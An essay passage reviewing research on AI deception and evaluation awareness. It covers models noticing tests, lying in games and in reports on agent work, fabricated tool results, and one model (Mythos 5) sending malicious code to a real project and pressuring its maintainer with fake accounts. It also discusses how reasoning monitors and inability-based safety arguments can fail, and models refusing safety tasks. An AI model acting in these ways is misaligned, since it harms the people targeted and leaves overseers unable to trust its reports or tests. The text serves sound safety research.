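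Companies now report on evaluation awareness when they release a model. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, cited by Li and colleagues, the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compared that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to coding agents and had both models redo the last step with simulated tools. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8 percent. The rate in the agents' original work was 0.76 percent.

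GPT-6 Astra's suspicion was correct, because the tools were fake. When another model was asked to pick the original from two versions, it picked the simulation with GPT-6 Astra 42.6 percent of the time. A perfect simulation would have been picked half the time. GPT-6 Astra's higher rate of suspicion may mean that it is better at noticing such flaws or more inclined to mention them. In some of the system card's other tests, GPT-6 Astra reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in others it did so less often.

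Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, found a higher rate in its own evaluations. The news site Forkast reports that GPT-6 Astra showed evaluation awareness in 41.1 percent of samples at high reasoning effort. Apollo thought that because of this awareness, the model's low rates of misbehavior "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether it was aligned, according to a passage quoted by the publication Transformer.

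The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, reported more signs that the model knew when it was being tested, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). This result and the percentages for GPT-6 Astra both depend on what the models write. A later model that mentions tests less often may be worse at recognizing them, or it may recognize them without saying so. Sahoo and colleagues warn that training can penalize a model for saying that it is being tested but not for knowing it. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did, so a low number of mentions would be less reassuring for GPT-6 Astra.

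## Deception and what predicts it

Recognizing a safety test would help a dangerous model only if it could also mislead the people running the test. Researchers have measured how often models mislead people, but they disagree about which misleading answers count as deception.

### Definitions with and without intention

The more demanding definitions of deception require intent. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) defines deceit as output that misrepresents what the system knows and is intended both to mislead the recipient and to achieve an objective. This definition is hard to apply to language models because researchers don't agree on how to tell whether a model intends anything.

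People who study animals have the same difficulty, and some of them use a functional definition instead. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, adapted one for language models from a 1986 framework by Robert Mitchell. A bird that feigns injury meets all four of its conditions:

1. A receiver notices a signal. (A fox sees a bird dragging its wing.)
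2. The sender benefits if the receiver responds in the usual way. (The fox follows the bird, which leads it away from the nest.)
3. The receiver responds that way because of what the signal normally means. (A dragging wing normally means that a bird is hurt.)
4. This time, the signal is false. (The bird can fly perfectly well.)

A bird whose display deceives a fox doesn't need to know what the fox believes, since evolution or learning could have produced the display. For a language model, Taylor and Bergen count anything that helps it carry out its instructions as a benefit. They call the model's output deceptive if it contradicts information the model has, and if a receiver who believed the output and acted on it would help the model reach its goal.

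Shkolnikov warns that output can look deceptive by accident. A program might flip one coin to decide whether to write that it will trade on insider information, and another to decide whether to write that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it writes that it will trade and not tell the user. Someone who saw only that statement might call the program deceitful, but the program has no goal that the secrecy would serve.

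An experiment can tell this program from a deceiver by varying whether secrecy brings a benefit. The benefit won't affect how the coins land, but a system that misleads people to get something should do it more when there is something to get.

### Mistakes, inventions and roles

Other false statements are harder to classify. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that tells a user there is strong clinical evidence that a supplement treats anxiety. The model may lack accurate information and fill the gap with something plausible. It may have mixed evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or the user's false belief may serve one of the model's goals, such as keeping the user talking.

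The sentence is the same in every case, and Shi and colleagues call every case deception because the user ends up with a false belief. They distinguish "strategic" deception, which a model selects because it serves a goal, from "behavioral" deception, which is a side effect of training. By Taylor and Bergen's stricter definition, a model that simply lacks the right information isn't deceiving anyone.

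Researchers can sometimes check what information a model had. Keller and Eisenmann describe a probe of Llama 3 8B's internal activity that distinguished clearly true statements from clearly false ones with 94 percent accuracy. If such a probe marks a statement as false and the model asserts it anyway, ignorance is a poor explanation. The model may still be repeating a common error from its training data, so the probe alone doesn't show deception.

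Shkolnikov compares a model playing a role to a person reading a misleading script aloud. The listener may be deceived, but the plan came from the script. In one experiment, GPT-4 played an investment manager who traded on an insider tip and then hid this from a fictional boss. Shkolnikov argues that the prompt supplied the role and its objective, so the result doesn't show that the model came up with a deceptive aim of its own.

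That matters for predicting what a model will do in other settings, but less to the person who is misled. The table applies both kinds of definition to some of these cases.

| Case | Functional deception? | Deliberate deception? |
|---|---|---|
| A bird feigns injury to protect its nest | Yes | Not necessarily |
| A program chooses its statements by flipping coins | No, because it has no goal | No |
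| A model with no better information invents a citation | No | No |
| A model writes a liar's lines for a novelist | No, because the novelist knows they are lies | No |
| A model poses as a satisfied customer because a company told it to | Yes | Disputed |
| An agent says it downloaded a file after an error message said there was no such file | Yes, if this makes the task look finished | Disputed |

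### Does deceiving require a grasp of false belief?

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner, who introduced the false-belief task in 1983, thought that deceiving someone was a sign of theory of mind. Keller and Eisenmann summarize their reasoning, which has four steps:

1. To deceive people on purpose is to aim at giving them a false belief.
2. A system can't aim at this unless it can represent someone else's false belief.
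3. Representing someone else's false belief is part of theory of mind.
4. So a system without theory of mind can't deceive people on purpose.

If this is right, a model that fails theory-of-mind tests can't deceive people deliberately. But it could still deceive them in the functional sense, as the bird does, and that is enough to defraud a customer or defeat a safety test. Some lies that look deliberate may not require the liar to understand false belief either. A small child may learn that saying "I brushed my teeth" ends the questions, without thinking about what the parent believes.

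In *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff (2023) tested whether the ability to understand false beliefs goes together with the ability to deceive. In one false-belief task, you point a visitor who wants to see an expensive item to the wrong room, and the model has to say where the visitor will look. In the matching deception task, the visitor is a burglar, and the model has to say which room you would point to if you wanted to prevent the theft.

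GPT-4 chose the deceptive option in 98 percent of these burglar tasks and in 100 percent of similar tasks about putting a misleading label on a box. GPT-2 XL chose it about half the time, as it would by guessing. Across ten models, the correlation between understanding false beliefs and deceiving was 0.61 for the burglar tasks and 0.67 for the label tasks.

These correlations are weak evidence for the argument. With ten models, a rough 95 percent interval for the correlation of 0.61 runs from about −0.03 to 0.90, which includes zero. The models also ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and nearly every ability improved over that range. One model that deceived reliably but failed false-belief questions would be stronger evidence against the argument than these correlations are for it.

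Hagendorff's tasks also measured models' capability to deceive rather than their propensity to do so. The prompts specified what the burglar wanted and what "you" wanted, so the model only had to find the action that fit those goals. ChatGPT often refused to help in the room tasks until Hagendorff told it to begin its answer with "I would".

A more direct test is to change what the recipient knows and see whether the model's behavior changes. Shkolnikov reports such experiments on two families of open models. In some of them, what the recipient knew affected the model's preference for a deceptive answer. In others, the model's behavior looked deceptive but lacked the mechanism that would make it deceit.

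### A game in which lying can pay

Taylor and Bergen tested whether models would deceive without being told to, using a game called Matching Pennies. The model and a partner each choose A or B. The model earns 20 points if the choices match, and the partner earns 20 if they differ. The model chooses first and sends the partner a free-form message. The partner then chooses without seeing the model's choice.

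Suppose the model has chosen A. If it says so, a trusting partner will choose B and win, but if it claims to have chosen B, the partner will choose A and the model will win. The model's instructions were to earn as many points for itself as possible, and they didn't mention lying.

The researchers registered their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4 Turbo, three Claude 3 models and a range of open models, and ran each one 144 times in every condition. A person who didn't know which condition each message came from read all 12,960 messages and recorded which choice each one claimed. A language model did the same, and a second person rated the 846 messages on which the two disagreed. A message counted as misrepresentation only if it named the wrong choice, so evasive messages didn't count.

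They compared the basic game with four variations.

| Variation | Models that misrepresented their choice significantly more often in the basic game |
|---|---|
| Nobody can earn any points | 11 of 18 |
| The partner has already chosen, so the message can't affect the result | 11 of 18 |
| Both players can get their best result by cooperating (a game called Stag Hunt) | 4 of 18 |
| The prompt adds "Remember that lying is morally wrong" | 8 of 18 |

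The first two results come from the same 11 models, which misrepresented their choices more often when they could gain from it and when the message could still make a difference. Random messages can't explain this pattern. A model that chose its messages by coin flip would name the wrong choice half the time, about the highest rate Taylor and Bergen observed in the basic game, but it would do so equally often in every variation.

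Models also misrepresented their choices in Stag Hunt, which is harder to explain. In 244 trials they announced the choice that could give both players a high payoff and then took the safe one, while in 66 trials they did the reverse. Taylor and Bergen suggest that the models were protecting themselves against an unreliable partner. They also consider a simpler explanation, that the models handled the numbers badly and treated Stag Hunt much like Matching Pennies.

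After the reminder about lying, GPT-4 Turbo never misrepresented its choices, but Llama 3 70B still did so fairly often. In an unplanned follow-up, Taylor and Bergen told Llama that its partner could also see the payoffs, and it misrepresented its choice less often. We would expect this if the model took account of what its partner knew, because a partner who knows what the model stands to gain has a reason to distrust it. But they tried this on only one model, and an extra sentence can change a model's behavior for other reasons.

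These results are evidence of a propensity to lie, since nobody asked the models to do so. But the propensity may be narrow, because the prompt gave the models a competitive goal that lying would serve, and bluffing is normal in many games. Taylor and Bergen acknowledge that the models may have learned about such games in training and taken on a deceptive role to fit. No person received the messages, so the study doesn't show whether they would have fooled anyone.

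### Does better reasoning predict deception?

Taylor and Bergen then asked whether models that reason better are also more sensitive to when lying benefits them. They measured this sensitivity by subtracting a model's rate of misrepresentation in a variation of the game from its rate in the basic game. A model that misrepresented its choice 40 percent of the time in the basic game and 10 percent of the time when nobody could earn points would score 30.

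They compared these scores with results on two reasoning tests. One has questions about what caused an event, and the other has puzzles about who is telling the truth. The table gives the Spearman correlations for 17 models. It leaves out Claude 3 Sonnet, which was no longer available for the reasoning tests.

| Basic game compared with | Causal reasoning | Truth-teller puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| No points to earn | 0.57 | 0.53 |
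| Partner has already chosen | 0.59 | Not significant |
| Stag Hunt | Not significant | 0.55 |

The paper describes the correlation of 0.59 as significant but prints its p-value as 0.12, which would not be significant. This must be a misprint, because the correlation of 0.57 has a p-value of 0.017, and a larger correlation among the same number of models can't have a larger p-value. The usual formula gives a p-value of about 0.012 or 0.013 for the correlation of 0.59.

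With so few models, all four figures are imprecise. To get a rough 95 percent interval for 0.57, we can convert the correlation r to a number z whose error is easier to calculate:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

This gives 0.648, with a standard error of 1/√(17 − 3), or 0.267. The range within 1.96 standard errors is 0.124 to 1.171, which converts back to correlations of about 0.12 to 0.82. The relationship could therefore be anywhere from very weak to very strong.

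Taylor and Bergen also tested six correlations, which gave them six chances to find a significant result. A simple correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by six, and none of the correlations meets the resulting threshold of 0.0083. All six were positive, as predicted, but they share the same models and the same basic game, so they aren't six independent confirmations. The researchers also didn't control for general capability, which could have raised the scores on both reasoning tests.

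Comparing closely related models avoids some of these problems. The study included two pairs of a plain model and a version with extra training in reasoning: Qwen3 30B Instruct and Thinking, and Mistral Small and Magistral. In both pairs, the reasoning version misrepresented its choices much more in the basic game, and the difference between the basic game and its variations was also larger. But reasoning versions usually get more training overall, which may matter more than the reasoning.

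Size was a poor predictor of deception. The four Gemma 3 models share much of their training and differ mainly in size, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Only the 12-billion-parameter model misrepresented its choices significantly more when lying could benefit it.

### Current models reporting on their own work

The models Taylor and Bergen tested are now old, and a two-choice game is unlike most of what people use AI for. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on office and programming tasks in which an agent has to report what it did. For example, the agent may learn from a tool that a file doesn't exist, and then have to say whether it downloaded the file.

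Each of the 1,532 tasks has a neutral version and one that gives the agent a reason to mislead. For example, an editor might warn that missing a deadline will mean failure and possible replacement, or a department might want to keep a conclusion that new evidence contradicts. The two versions otherwise have the same facts and tools. The table shows how often each model acted deceptively in each version, with the neutral one first.

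| Model | Using tools (%) | Coding (%) | Long tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 19 → 78 | 7 → 44 | 51 → 99 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 24 → 81 | 4 → 22 | 22 → 99 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5 → 46 | 11 → 27 | 6 → 85 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 → 37 | 2 → 32 | 2 → 48 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 → 67 | 13 → 28 | 55 → 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11 → 36 | 22 → 68 | 53 → 79 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9 → 36 | 20 → 64 | 58 → 83 |
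| Grok 4.5 | 6 → 55 | 5 → 40 | 3 → 100 |
| GLM 5.3-Flash | 5 → 27 | 2 → 11 | 33 → 94 |

The rate rose in all 27 comparisons, and this rise is better evidence of deception than either rate alone. Giving the agent the facts rules out ignorance, but in a long task an agent may lose track of them and file a false report by mistake. It should lose track about equally often in both versions, so forgetting can't easily explain the rise.

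Claude Fable 5 judged the agents' conduct, and three of the models it judged were from the same company. Volunteers checked 100 cases, and their majority view agreed with the judge in 97.

A model's behavior in one kind of task was a poor guide to its behavior in another. In the versions with a reason to mislead, the Spearman correlation between the nine models' deception rates was about 0.67 for tool use and long tasks, −0.13 for tool use and coding, and −0.30 for coding and long tasks. With nine models, none of these correlations can be distinguished from zero. Behavior under neutral conditions could also be a poor guide. Grok 4.5 deceived in only 3 percent of neutral long tasks but in nearly all of those that gave it a reason to.

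Capability didn't consistently predict deception either. Xu and colleagues compared the models' rates of deception with their scores on outside benchmarks, and found that more capable models generally deceived less in tool use but slightly more in coding. GLM 5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol had similar scores for long tasks, but when they had a reason to mislead, GLM 5.3-Flash deceived 94 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 48 percent. Taylor and Bergen found that better reasoners are more sensitive to the benefits of lying, so their finding doesn't appear to extend to all kinds of work.

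Giving a model more reasons to deceive didn't always make it deceive more often. Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 an incentive to deceive, then added pressure, conflicting goals and a chance to avoid detection. Its deception rate fell from 58.7 to 19.3 percent, while its refusal rate rose from 24.2 to 57.0 percent. They think the combined prompts made the manipulation obvious. A safety test with an obviously manipulative scenario could therefore underestimate how often a model deceives when the incentive is subtler.

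Most benchmarks also test for only one kind of deception. Shi and colleagues reviewed 50, and all test for made-up content. Only nine test for leaving out something important, and three touch on statements that are technically true but misleading. A model could do well on most of these benchmarks and still mislead people by choosing which facts to mention.

### Signals inside the network

Asking a model afterward what it intended is not a reliable way to find out. Shkolnikov describes a game in which a model is asked to secretly pick a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". If the software always selects the most probable token up to that point, the model is in the same state in every run. If the software then samples the final answer at random from the model's probabilities, the model may name 7 in one run and 3 in another, even though it can't have settled on a different number in each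 run before the last question. Similarly, a model may make up its explanation for a lie after telling it.

Internal activity recorded before the lie is better evidence. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent based on Qwen3-14B that ran into problems such as a broken tool or a missing file. The agent sometimes reported the problem and sometimes invented a result without being told to. The researchers trained a detector on 1,500 runs and tested it on 500 others, using only internal activity from before the first step that revealed whether the agent would report the problem or invent a result.

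The detector distinguished runs that would turn out honest from those that would turn out deceptive with an AUROC of 0.89, and did about as well (0.90) without the last seven steps before the revealing one. At the start of a run it was barely better than chance (0.51), but its AUROC rose to 0.80 after ten steps. This suggests that the agent's tendency to deceive developed as the task went wrong, rather than from a plan it had at the start.

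Li and colleagues then shifted the network's activity toward the pattern typical of honest runs, which turned 56 percent of the selected deceptive runs into honest ones. The activity therefore seems to influence what the agent does. Shi and colleagues argue that strategic deception should leave traces of what the recipient believes, as well as of what is true. The activity could reflect something like "the user will believe this", or only that the agent has given up on finding the file and started guessing. The detector doesn't distinguish between these two possibilities.

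Ready-made labels for internal features have worked less well. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had 38 models play a game they would probably lose if they admitted their secret role. Every model lied about its role at least once. In the models they could inspect, features that software had labeled as related to deception rarely became active during the lies. Turning more than 100 of these features up or down didn't stop the lying, although turning down a feature for bananas did keep a model from mentioning bananas.

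The study was small, with 2 to 30 games per model. It also doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, who found their pattern by comparing actual honest and deceptive runs. A feature labeled "deception and betrayal" may respond to stories about betrayal, and a model doesn't need that feature to lie about its own role.

### The comparison with ape language

In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers tried to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want a system to have, was repeating mistakes from that period.

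The excitement about apes faded after the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that trainers had been prompting his signs without realizing it. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, began "Give orange me give eat orange me eat orange". Nim may have just been producing signs until someone gave him the fruit.

Summerfield and colleagues criticize the work on scheming for relying on anecdotes, often lacking control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing results in exaggerated language. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 pretended to be blind to get a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. People who repeat it rarely mention that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

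They also think that alarming stories can disguise ordinary behavior. If researchers tell a model to finish a set of problems and also to shut down, it may carry on with the problems, which sounds like resistance to human control. But a model told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better might waver in the same way, and nobody would find that threatening.

A defender of this research can reply that the evidence needed depends on the claim. One clear case is enough to show that a model can do something, or that a company's safety training doesn't always work, but researchers need control conditions to show how often the behavior occurs. Taylor and Bergen cite the criticism and designed their variations partly to meet it. Xu and colleagues' paired tasks also provide a control, though their scenarios are still designed to push the agent toward deception.

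The complaint about language is harder to settle. Summerfield and colleagues object to saying that models "pretend" or are "willing" to cause harm, because a model can play many characters and has no single identity. They compare it to an actor who plays a convincing gangster on stage but may not be violent at home. But most users meet the same character, the helpful assistant, and it is reasonable to ask what that character tends to do. The comparison also fails once a model can act in the world, because a model playing a corrupt trader with access to a real account could make the trades, which an actor on stage does not do.

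## What passing or failing a test of understanding shows about safety

People find reassurance in opposite beliefs about machine understanding. Some think a model without real understanding can't scheme or deceive anyone. Others expect a model that understands what people want, and why, to act accordingly.

### "It doesn't really understand, so it can't deceive anyone"

The first inference goes like this:

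1. To deceive people or scheme against them, a system has to understand what it is doing.
2. This model doesn't really understand anything.
3. So this model can't deceive people or scheme against them.

The first premise is the weak one. It is plausible if "understand" means having particular abilities, such as keeping track of what someone knows, but people who assert the second premise often use the word differently. Searle would deny that a computer understands no matter how well it performs, so his denial doesn't rule out any ability.

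In July 2026, during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. It then created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into approving the code. According to Liu and Gold of CNN, AISI had never seen unprompted deception this severe aimed at a real person. Someone who accepts the Chinese room argument can deny that Mythos 5 understood any of this, but the maintainer had to deal with the fake accounts whether or not it did.

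### Inability arguments

Evaluators can repair the inference by replacing "understanding" with an ability they can test. The result is an inability argument:

1. A certain harm requires a certain ability.
2. Testers tried hard to get the model to show this ability, and it couldn't.
3. So the model can't cause the harm, unless new evidence overturns one of the first two steps.

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind made such an argument about scheming in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). They held that a model would need to be able to get around oversight and to reason about itself and its circumstances to cause severe harm by scheming. They wrote five tests of the first ability and eleven of the second. They argued that a model that failed these tests almost certainly couldn't cause severe harm in this way. None of the models they tested showed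 a worrying level of either ability.

The first step fails if a model can cause the harm without the ability. Aoshima and Akiyama's conclusion that small models couldn't scheme is open to this objection, because a model might mislead people even if it can't answer questions about false beliefs. The second step fails if the model succeeds with better tools, clearer instructions or further training.

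An inability argument can also fail if the testers stopped too soon. If a model fails all of 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3 percent (at 95 percent confidence). At that rate, someone who tried ten times would have about a 26 percent chance of at least one success. A useful inability argument therefore includes the number of attempts the testers made and the number an attacker could make.

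A safety argument can't substitute "real understanding" for a named ability. There is no agreed test that would show understanding was missing, and on some views no behavior could show that it was present, so no result could overturn a finding that it was missing. The argument can work if the evaluator defines understanding as a specific ability, such as applying a security concept to unfamiliar software. But then that ability supports the conclusion, and the evaluator doesn't need the word "understanding".

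### What developers did when models passed

Developers' safety frameworks use inability arguments when they set a capability threshold and require stronger protections for any model that might cross it. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Under its framework, this uncertainty was enough to justify the safeguards, even though Anthropic hadn't concluded that Opus 4 could provide such help. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent two months later.

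Safeguards against misuse don't show what a model will do on its own, so evaluators also began to test models' propensities. UK AISI describes this as a much harder scientific problem than testing what models can do. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues had four frontier models work as coding assistants inside a simulated AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. They found no confirmed cases, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused safety-related tasks, which left them no opportunity to sabotage those tasks.

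Another replacement is to monitor what a model writes while it reasons. This works only if the model can't do the dangerous part of its thinking without writing it down, so it also relies on something the model can't do. Models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, and Lindsey notes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic's interpretability team is responding with monitors that track a model's internal activity.

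### "It understands what we want, so it will do it"

The second inference also has two premises:

1. This model understands what people want and why they want it.
2. A system that understands this will act accordingly.
3. So this model will act accordingly.

The second premise is the weak one here. A driver can know the speed limit and the reasons for it and still speed. AISI's testers had relied on something like this inference. They hadn't told the models not to manipulate people, and according to Cyber Daily, they said afterward that "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary" for models with alignment training.

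The test was a security challenge in which a model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI left internet access on and turned some safety filters off. It also misconfigured the challenge, leaving no apparent solution, which may have pushed the models toward more extreme methods. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

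In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August AISI still wasn't sure when the agent "understood it was taking real world action". If Mythos 5 had sincerely mistaken a person for a simulation, better understanding might have prevented the attack.

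*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation. When a task becomes too long for a model to take in at once, software replaces the earlier work with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access or asked it about the maintainer.

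With about four of the 16 additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that attacking would be harmful and outside its task. But with all 16, it still continued to attack or prepare to attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also told it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. Information about who would be harmed therefore had no visible effect on its behavior, although an explicit prohibition changed it greatly.

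Results may differ on shorter tasks. Nayan and colleagues found that telling 35 open models "this is a real situation" reduced their average rate of compliance with harmful requests from 18.0 to 12.2 percent.

### Did Mythos 5 know at the time?

A defender of the second inference could reply that Mythos 5 lacked the relevant understanding while attacking. Asking a model whether a person would be harmed makes it consider the question, just as asking where John thinks the cat is makes it consider John's beliefs. The models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested often didn't consider harm on their own. They mentioned it in their written reasoning in only 11 to 57 percent of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model.

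The gap between what models said and what they did also depended on the wording of the question. Six of seven models often attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three of them, including Mythos 5.

But Mythos 5's mistakes tended to favor the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave about whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 favored that conclusion. Mythos 5's most common argument was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep one. It sometimes treated dates in 2026 as a sign of fakery, although it was released that year. It also used such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a general lack of ability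 is a poor explanation.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", because the errors all supported continuing with the task. They suspect training rewarded the model for reaching conclusions that let it finish its work, but they didn't have the training data to check. In the runs with all 16 additions, the longer Mythos 5 worked, the more often it said the maintainer was simulated, though it had no new evidence for this. So a model that gives the right answer before a task may no longer give it halfway through.

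The second premise also requires the model to recall what it knows during the task and to give that knowledge enough weight to stop. The experiment shows that at least one of these conditions failed, but not which one.

Motivated reasoning also makes monitoring harder. In a separate incident at Anthropic, a monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct because the model's written reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

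### Two zeros with different explanations

The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges in which the models could attack outsiders. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task, and the main consideration in its reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (%) | Main reason when it didn't |
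|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60 | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8 | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1 | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it couldn't work out how to proceed. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have continued. Opus 5.5 usually cited the limits of its task or the harm of continuing, which is more reassuring. But newer Anthropic models also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of runs, so the researchers can't say how much of the improvement since Mythos 5 came from better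 alignment.

Two of the other figures are also uncertain. Opus 4.8 ran out of room in 153 of its 200 runs, so its rate might otherwise have been higher. GPT-6 Astra correctly described its tool results as fabricated in 89 percent of runs, and it might act differently with real ones.

### Training on reasons

Understanding is still relevant to safety because developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet. They need its good behavior to carry over to new situations, and a model that has learned the reasons for a rule may apply it more widely than one that has learned only examples.

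*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on older Claude models. The researchers measured how often a model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in fictional dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22 percent of the time. They then trained copies of it on different kinds of examples.

| What the training examples showed | Text (millions of tokens) | Misbehavior after training (%) |
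|---|---|---|
| An AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 | 15 |
| The same, with more discussion of its values | 30 | About 3 |
| More examples of that kind | 85 | About 1 |
| An AI advising a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 | 0 to 1 |

The advice examples were the least like the test, since the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. Yet it took about 28 times as much text resembling the test to match their effect on it. They also improved behavior more on a broader set of checks, so the model had learned more than how to pass the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone during the test, but it misbehaved much more than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

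Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The results fit that conclusion, but the better examples also differed in other ways. Most of the benefit of the advice examples depended on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, misbehavior was 19 percent. Rewriting could have improved the advice as well as the reasons for it. In another experiment, safety training worked better when descriptions of unneeded tools were added, and variety is a better explanation for that than a deeper grasp of ethics.

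The researchers came closest to measuring understanding when they trained models on documents about the constitution. Models that recalled its contents better also blackmailed less. But some models were trained on more of these documents than others, which could have improved both their recall and their behavior. Later training improved recall of the constitution without improving answers to open-ended questions about values. Models also gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", so a model can describe Claude's values without giving them as its own.

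What a model learns first can affect what it learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained each of two models on documents about a different statement of intended behavior, then gave both the same alignment training. The models ended up with different values.

Training on reasons has not solved the problem. Anthropic had used these methods on every production model since Opus 4.5, presumably including Mythos 5, released in June 2026. In December Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Testing whether a model can explain its developer's values would not reveal that difference, just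 as asking students to define a concept does not show whether they can use it.

### What an evaluator should report

For each test, an evaluator should name the ability it measures, or say that it measures a propensity instead. The evaluator should also state what they infer from the result, and which rival explanation the testers ruled out and how.

| Test | What it measures | Inference it could support | Rival explanation to rule out |
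|---|---|---|---|
| False-belief stories | Tracking what someone wrongly believes | A model that fails can't plan lies that depend on this | It would succeed if it could reason in writing first |
| Sorting transcripts into tests and real use | Recognizing a test | A model that fails can't save its good behavior for tests | It recognizes tests in other settings, or hides that it does |
| Getting around simulated oversight | Evading monitors | A model that fails can't evade similar monitors | The testers gave it poor tools or too few attempts |
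| Questions about a developer's values | Stating what the developer wants and why | A model that passes can give this information when asked | It is reciting a text it can't apply |
| Simulated work with a chance to do harm | A propensity | A model that behaves well will do so in similar work | It suspected a test, or something got in its way |

Such a report on GPT-5.5 would state that the model did not try to deliver malicious code in any of 500 simulated runs, that this result measures its propensity to do so in security challenges, and that it stopped mainly because of practical barriers. Anyone deciding whether to give GPT-5.5 access to a real network would then know to ask for another test with those barriers removed.
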